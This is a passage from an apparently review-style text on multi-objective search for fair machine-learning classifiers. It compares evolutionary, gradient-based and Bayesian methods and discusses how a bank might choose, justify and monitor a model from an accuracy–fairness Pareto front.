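Brookhouse and Freitas compared their accuracy-first search with NSGA-II, using the same encoding, budget and four fairness measures for both, but NSGA-II averaged the measures into one objective. They used the accuracy-first rule to pick one model from each NSGA-II front. The accuracy-first search had higher accuracy, again measured by the geometric mean, on 18 of the 21 problems (p = 0.001). On each of the four fairness measures, it did better on 11 problems and worse on 10, so there is no sign that the extra accuracy made its models less fair.

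The accuracy-first model dominated 18% of the 5,170 models on the NSGA-II fronts across all problems, and only 1% dominated it, even though comparing a single model with a whole front should favour NSGA-II. In the other 81% of cases, neither model was better on both objectives. These cases include many NSGA-II models that trade accuracy for fairness.

These results are less certain than they look, because 12 of the 21 problems come from two small datasets about students and the model picked from the NSGA-II fronts seems to have been tested on very few people. On the smaller student dataset, all of that model's scores for consistency (whether similar people get the same prediction) are multiples of 0.005, which is what one test set of 40 people with five neighbours each would give. The accuracy-first scores don't follow this pattern and are probably averages over ten test sets. With so few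 people, a small difference in fairness would be easy to miss.

### Gradient-based training

Gradient-based methods are the main alternative for neural networks. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, train on several fairness objectives at once. They replace each yes-or-no prediction in a fairness measure with a smooth value:

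tanh(3 × max(0, score))

The classifier approves anyone with a positive score. An applicant with a score of 1 counts as 0.995 of an approval, but one with a score of 0.1 counts as only 0.29. A constant larger than 3 would match the real decisions more closely but make the gradient harder to use.

In each step, the method looks for a change that improves every objective. It calculates the gradient gᵢ of each objective, divides it by that objective's initial value to put them on a similar scale, and chooses non-negative weights αᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

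‖Σ αᵢgᵢ‖²

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 0) for error and (−1, 1) for unfairness. Adding them gives (1, 1). A small step against this vector would reduce error but leave unfairness unchanged. The method chooses weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which give (0.2, 0.6), and a small step against this vector reduces both objectives equally. If the smallest possible vector is zero, no small change improves both objectives, and the network is called Pareto stationary, though it may still be far from the true front.

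Padh and colleagues get a Pareto front from one training run by saving the network after every pass through the data and keeping the non-dominated versions. This takes very little compute, but it covers only the trade-offs that one network reaches during training. With approval gaps by race and by sex as two fairness objectives, their method had a hypervolume of 0.61 on COMPAS, compared with 0.55 for minimising a sum of the losses. On census income, the hypervolumes were 0.60 and 0.30, respectively.

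They consider evolutionary hyperparameter search infeasible for large models, because it has to train and evaluate a model for each of hundreds of settings. However, they didn't run such a search, and their network was small, with hidden layers of 60 and 25 nodes. Their results show that gradient-based training can handle several fairness objectives with little computation, but not that it works better than evolutionary search.

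APFEx, by Mondal and colleagues, also trains by gradient. Bilevel optimisation nests one problem inside another. For example, the inner problem may be to train the model, and the outer one to adjust how much each group's loss counts. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* proposes a bilevel framework. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to learn a front by gradient. These methods all need a model that can learn by gradient and a smooth version of each fairness measure, so they can't train an ordinary random forest.

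### Bayesian hyperparameter search

Bayesian search is the closest alternative to evolving hyperparameters, because it also works with any classifier and with exact fairness measures. It fits a statistical model to the results of the settings tried so far. The model predicts the error and the approval gap of untried settings, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search then trains a classifier with the most promising settings, updates the predictions and repeats.

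One way to define "most promising" is by expected gain in hypervolume. With the front of A, B and C and a reference point of (0.30, 0.30), a new model at (0.20, 0.07) would add 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. If the statistical model predicts that some settings have a 50% chance of reaching that point and will otherwise add nothing, their expected gain is 0.00075, so the search would try them before settings that are certain to add 0.0005.

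Bayesian search chooses each candidate carefully, which makes sense when training is slow and there are only a few settings, such as the five that Valdivia and colleagues evolve. It typically uses 50 to 200 trainings. It works less well with thousands of evolved weights, and its standard statistical model, a Gaussian process, becomes slow after a few thousand evaluations. None of the evolutionary studies compared here tested Bayesian search, so its advantage in fairness problems is plausible but unproven. For studies that evolve hyperparameters, it is the most important missing comparison.

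### What each method costs

| Method | Training for one front | Can use exact fairness measures | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | About 200 to 15,000 full trainings, or up to 30,000 short bursts | Yes | Cost |
| Random search | Any number, and easy to run in parallel | Yes | Wasteful if good candidates are rare |
| Bayesian search | Typically 50 to 200 full trainings | Yes | Suits only short lists of settings |
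| Gradient training on several objectives | One run if saved versions suffice, otherwise one per compromise | No | Needs smooth objectives |
| Blended reweighting | About 20 full trainings | Only to choose among the results | Covers few compromises |
| Separate thresholds | One full training | Yes | Needs each person's group at decision time |

For a new problem, it makes sense to start with threshold adjustment, reweighting and a small random search, which together may take less than an hour on a tabular dataset. Evolutionary search is worth the computing time if it clearly improves on their combined Pareto front in the range of trade-offs that matters to the user.

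### Larger models

The evolutionary studies compared here all use tabular data and small models. FairRF's largest dataset has 45,222 rows. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* states that evolution scales poorly, but it cites a 2022 reference for this rather than testing it in a new experiment.

Whole networks are hard to evolve because they need so much memory and training time. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a population of 100 needs 1.4 terabytes. If each candidate took an hour to train, 1,000 candidates would take about six weeks on one processor.

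A search can avoid most of this computation by evolving only the final layer, a small add-on, the decision thresholds or the wording of a prompt, while keeping the rest of the large model fixed. Changing a prompt or a threshold needs no training, so evaluating a candidate only requires running the model on the validation data.

Researchers have started to apply evolutionary and related search methods outside tabular classification. D'Alosio and Moussa cite Hort and colleagues, who used multi-objective evolution to reduce bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They also cite *SustainDiffusion*, a 2026 study by some of the same researchers that optimises the social and environmental sustainability of the image generator Stable Diffusion. *EvoPref* (2026) uses multi-objective evolution to align language models with people's preferences. Generating images and following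 preferences differ from classification, so success there wouldn't show that evolution can find a good front between accuracy and group fairness in a large classifier. A direct test could use evolution to fine-tune the final layer of a large text classifier, and compare the results with random search and gradient training on the same budget.

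## Choosing a model from the front

A front narrows the choice to models that no other available model dominates, but someone still has to pick one. That choice depends on how much extra error they would accept for a smaller approval gap, which dominance does not determine. The examples below reuse the loan models A (0.15, 0.20), B (0.18, 0.10) and C (0.25, 0.04), with error first and approval gap second.

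### Limits and exchange rates

The simplest rule sets a limit on one objective and picks the best remaining model on the other. If the bank wants the lowest error with a gap of at most 0.10, it gets B. The limit can also apply to accuracy. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), which uses a grid search instead of evolution, selects for each stakeholder the model that does best on their preferred fairness measure, among those whose accuracy is within five percentage points of that of a model trained without regard to fairness. If A is that baseline, this rule also picks B, because C is ten points less accurate than A.

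Limits are easy to explain, but changing one slightly can lead to a different model. Tightening the gap limit from 0.10 to 0.09 replaces B with C and adds seven percentage points of error. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) warns that limits are hard to set in advance and can exclude models with a better compromise. With a front, the bank can at least see how much error each limit would add before choosing one.

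The law rarely supplies a ready-made limit. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests choosing the best-performing model with an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.8, where the ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the favoured group's. But *Can Fairness be Automated?* notes that this "four-fifths rule" comes from a narrow area of US employment law. Whether a model passes also depends on how many people the bank approves. B, with its gap of 0.10, passes only if the bank approves at least 50% of the favoured group.

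Among the models within the limits, the bank can compare what each step along the front costs.

| Step | Extra wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants | Reduction in gap | Points of gap per point of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30 | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| B to C | 70 | 0.06 | 0.9 |

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a hypothetical negotiation between a bank and representatives of the people affected, using a Pareto front drawn from about 160,000 decision rules. They start with the two ends of the front and then look at the points between. Near the bank's preferred end, a small gain for the bank requires a large loss of fairness, so the representatives can argue that the bank should stop short of its maximum.

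### Knee points and the worst shortfall

A knee point is a place on the front where a small further gain on either objective costs a lot on the other. One way to find it appears in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), an engineering study without fairness measures. The method rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1, draws a line between the two ends of the front and picks the point farthest from it. After rescaling, A is at (0, 1), C at (1, 0) and B at (0.30, 0.375), so B's distance from the line is

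(1 − 0.30 − 0.375) / √2 = 0.23

and B is the knee. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) defines the knee by exchange rates instead. For each model, we find the largest ratio of gain to loss from moving to any other model, and the knee is the model for which this ratio is smallest. The ratio is 3.3 for A, 1.2 for C and 0.9 for B, so B is again the knee.

The distance method can go wrong in two ways. If B is missing and the front consists of A, D (0.22, 0.12) and C, the point farthest from the line is D, even though it lies on the wrong side. The code should therefore count only points on the good side. The knee also depends on the ends of the front. Adding the classifier that refuses everybody (0.49, 0) changes the line and moves the knee from B to C, so we should apply the limits before looking for a knee.

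Another rule applies the Chebyshev formula to a finished front and picks the model with the smallest worst weighted shortfall. A model's score is the larger of its weighted distances from the best error, here 0.15, and the best approval gap, here 0.04. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use this rule after an NSGA-II search with three objectives. One is the approval gap, an ordinary fairness measure, and another compares how stable the model's explanations are for different groups.

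| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst shortfall, equal weights | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 | B |
| Worst shortfall, gap counts double | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | C |
| Distance from the line (knee) | 0 | 0.23 | 0 | B |

If the bank cares twice as much about the gap as about error, the worst-shortfall rule selects C, but the knee is still B. Because the knee does not depend on anyone's preferences, it is a good starting point for discussion but a poor basis for the final choice.

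The weights also have to account for the objectives' different ranges. On the German credit data, the model Popoola and Sheppard select has an approval gap of 0.15 and an explanation gap of 0.003. With equal weights and no rescaling, the explanation gap would almost never be the worst shortfall, so it would hardly affect the choice.

People can set weights more sensibly once they have seen the front. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) optimise a predictive score and four fairness measures with NSGA-III, then choose a model by weighted sum. In their law school admissions example, two hypothetical stakeholders, a university and its equality committee, first give equal weight to the predictive score and the acceptance gap. The front then shows a conflict with individual fairness. Of two models with similar error, one accepts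 13% of Black applicants and the other 8%. The first has the smaller acceptance gap (18 percentage points against 23) but accepts more unqualified applicants, whose results could reinforce prejudice if they struggled. The stakeholders therefore reduce the weight on the acceptance gap to 0.2 and give individual fairness 0.3. A weighted sum can still miss good models on non-convex parts of the front, so it would be safer to make the final choice by minimising the worst shortfall on any objective.

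### Why the ends are often useless

The model at each end of a front has the best value for one objective, however poor its values for the others. The next table shows the average accuracy of the models at the ends of the fronts that Zhang and colleagues found with two fairness measures.

| Dataset | Lowest cross-entropy | Lowest individual unfairness | Lowest group unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
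| LSAT | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Student | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| German | 77% | 71% | 71% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 47% | 58% |
| Dutch | 83% | 57% | 70% |
| Adult | 86% | 25% | 80% |
| Default | 82% | 22% | 74% |
| Bank | 90% | 13% | 82% |

COMPAS, at 47% against 65%, is not the worst case. On three other datasets, the model with the least individual unfairness is right at most a quarter of the time. The Default data is about credit card customers, 22.1% of whom default. Predicting that every customer will default gives an accuracy of 22.1% and, with α = 2, an individual unfairness of

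0.221 × 0.779 / (2 × 1.779²) = 0.027

Both numbers match the reported ones, so the "fairest" network almost certainly labels everyone a defaulter.

Choosing the model with the lowest group unfairness can also be a poor trade-off. On Bank, the model with the lowest cross-entropy already has almost no group unfairness. Choosing the model with the lowest group unfairness instead reduces it by about one millionth and lowers accuracy by 7.6 percentage points.

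On LSAT and Student, the models at all three ends of the front have nearly the same accuracy, so any of them could be a reasonable choice. A model at an end should be checked against the same limits as any other model and excluded if it fails them.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

An ensemble avoids picking a single model by averaging the predictions of several. Zhang and colleagues built four ensembles from the fronts of their search with eight fairness measures:

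- EnsAll uses every non-dominated network.
- EnsBest uses only the best-performing ones, apparently the best on each objective.
- EnsKnee uses 50 networks from around knee points.
- EnsDiv uses 50 networks that differ as much as possible.

They compared these with five existing ensembles, each combining three to six ordinary classifiers, such as a nearest-neighbour model, a decision tree and a random forest. The existing ensembles use fairness to weight their members' votes, but not to train the members. The test covered 15 datasets, with 30 trials on each. The overall score was the geometric mean of the error and the eight fairness measures, and lower was better. The table shows average ranks among the nine ensembles, where 1 is best.

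| Ensemble | Rank on the overall score | Rank on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EnsBest | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| EnsKnee | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| EnsAll | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| EnsDiv | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Best existing ensemble | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Other four existing ensembles | 5.3 to 6.3 | 2.7 to 4.5 |

EnsBest had the best overall rank but the worst rank on accuracy. It was significantly better overall than each existing ensemble on seven to nine datasets, and significantly worse on three or four. All five existing ensembles beat it on Adult, Bank and Diabetes. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced outcomes in Adult and Bank.

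The geometric mean makes this success hard to interpret, because one value close to zero can outweigh many bad ones. An ensemble that scores 0.10 on all nine measures has a mean of 0.10. Another that scores 0.20 on eight measures and 0.0001 on the ninth has a mean of 0.086, so it ranks higher despite being twice as bad on eight of the nine measures. A classifier that refuses everybody would score 0, the best possible score. EnsBest also ranked first on the difference between approval rates and last on their ratio, which can happen when a classifier approves very few people in either group.

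Even a good ensemble leaves a choice to make, because the rule for picking its members determines which compromise it offers. The ensemble's behaviour also can't be predicted from the members' scores, since averaging can change who crosses the approval threshold. The method in *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* (2023) therefore scores whole groups of members on error and one measure of bias. That search can return a front of ensembles, and a person then has to choose one.

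### Who should choose

The developers know how the models work, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many wrong decisions a smaller gap is worth. d'Alosio and colleagues assign the fairness requirement to domain experts, with legal experts where necessary, and its implementation to engineers. In a bank, the person responsible for lending decisions should make the final choice after hearing from people those decisions affect.

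Those people may not agree at first. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI expertise each stated their preferred fairness measures before any negotiation, and they did not agree on a measure or even a type of measure. Only two favoured group fairness, which most evolutionary studies optimise, and only one chose equal opportunity first. Consulting people after the search may therefore reveal that it optimised the wrong measure, which is a reason to consult them beforehand too.

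The choice should depend on a model's consequences rather than its scores. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates lending policies for the German credit data by the bank's expected profit and the benefit to applicants. It doesn't use evolution, and it considers one definition of fairness at a time. Many policies that are optimal on accuracy and equal opportunity do poorly on profit and benefit. The definition of fairness also matters. With separate thresholds for each group, a policy can serve the worst-off group well and keep about 98% of the bank's maximum utility, whereas making the groups' benefits equal leaves less than 75%.

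### What a front can justify

Gupta and colleagues argue that stakeholders should see such differences before they commit to a fairness rule. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) adds that a front can help auditors work out which values a deployed system reflects. A front may also matter in court. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, connect it to the legal search for less discriminatory alternatives, where the question is whether a decision maker could have met its goal with less inequality. A bank that used D while B was available would struggle to defend itself, since B is better on both objectives. If it used A, the front would show that halving the gap raises error by three points, but a court would still have to decide whether that increase is reasonable.

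Critics object that framing the choice as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is biased. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, note that researchers often discuss the "cost of fairness" but rarely the cost of accuracy, so people have to justify pursuing fairness but not accuracy. They also argue that treating the two as opposites hides cases where they improve together, and that fairness involves much more than equality between numbers. *Can Fairness be Automated?* describes the related danger of automation bias, where people trust a system's suggestion without examining it. For example, a bank could present B as "the optimal model" when someone has decided that 30 more wrong decisions are acceptable.

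Defenders can reply that every classifier involves such a decision, and that training a single model hides it. A front also doesn't assume that the objectives conflict, because a model that is best on every objective dominates all the others and is the only one on the front. Every fairness measure is a simplification, but *Can Fairness be Automated?* argues that refusing to measure fairness would just continue current practice.

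The critics' best answer is that the data can be wrong. Cooper and Abrams give the example of US lenders who refused qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. Suppose the records for our 1,000 applicants wrongly list 20 good borrowers in group 2 as defaulters. Approving those 20 would raise the measured error by two percentage points but lower the true error by two. The front would then show a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that doesn't exist, and no selection rule could correct it. A front also leaves out remedies that aren't classifiers. In criminal justice, for example, sending people whom a model labels high-risk to a community programme instead of jail would make false positives less harmful without changing any predictions.

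Being on the front is not enough to justify choosing a model. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for some fairness measures, the optimal rules can favour people who are less likely to succeed over more promising members of the same group. Most banks would probably not want to defend such a rule to the applicants they refused.

A front is therefore good evidence for rejecting a dominated model, as long as the labels and measures are sound. The bank can't use it to justify choosing B over A, and has to argue openly for that choice based on how it affects people and money.

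### What to record and recheck

The record of the choice should let an outsider reconstruct it. It should include:

1. The whole front, with each model's approval rate and error rates by group.
2. The limits and weights, who set them, and whether they had already seen the front.
3. The names of those who chose and those they consulted, including any objections.
4. The nearest alternatives on either side, and why the bank rejected them.
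5. Known problems with the labels, and any fairness measures that got worse.

After deployment, the bank can recheck approval rates as soon as it makes decisions. Error rates take longer, because borrowers need time to repay or default, and the bank never observes the outcomes of people it refused. Small changes in the approval-rate gap between groups are often noise. With 500 applicants per group and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.03, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.13 in one month is weak evidence of a real change by itself.

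The bank should also check whether the mix of applicants has changed and how often staff override the model, since overrides change the decisions applicants receive. If the bank retrains on its own lending data, its earlier refusals influence what the next model learns, which can reinforce a bias.

If the limits change, the bank may be able to switch to another model on the saved front without running a new search, an advantage that *Can Fairness be Automated?* points out. The bank should first re-score the saved models on recent data, because the old front was computed from data on earlier applicants.
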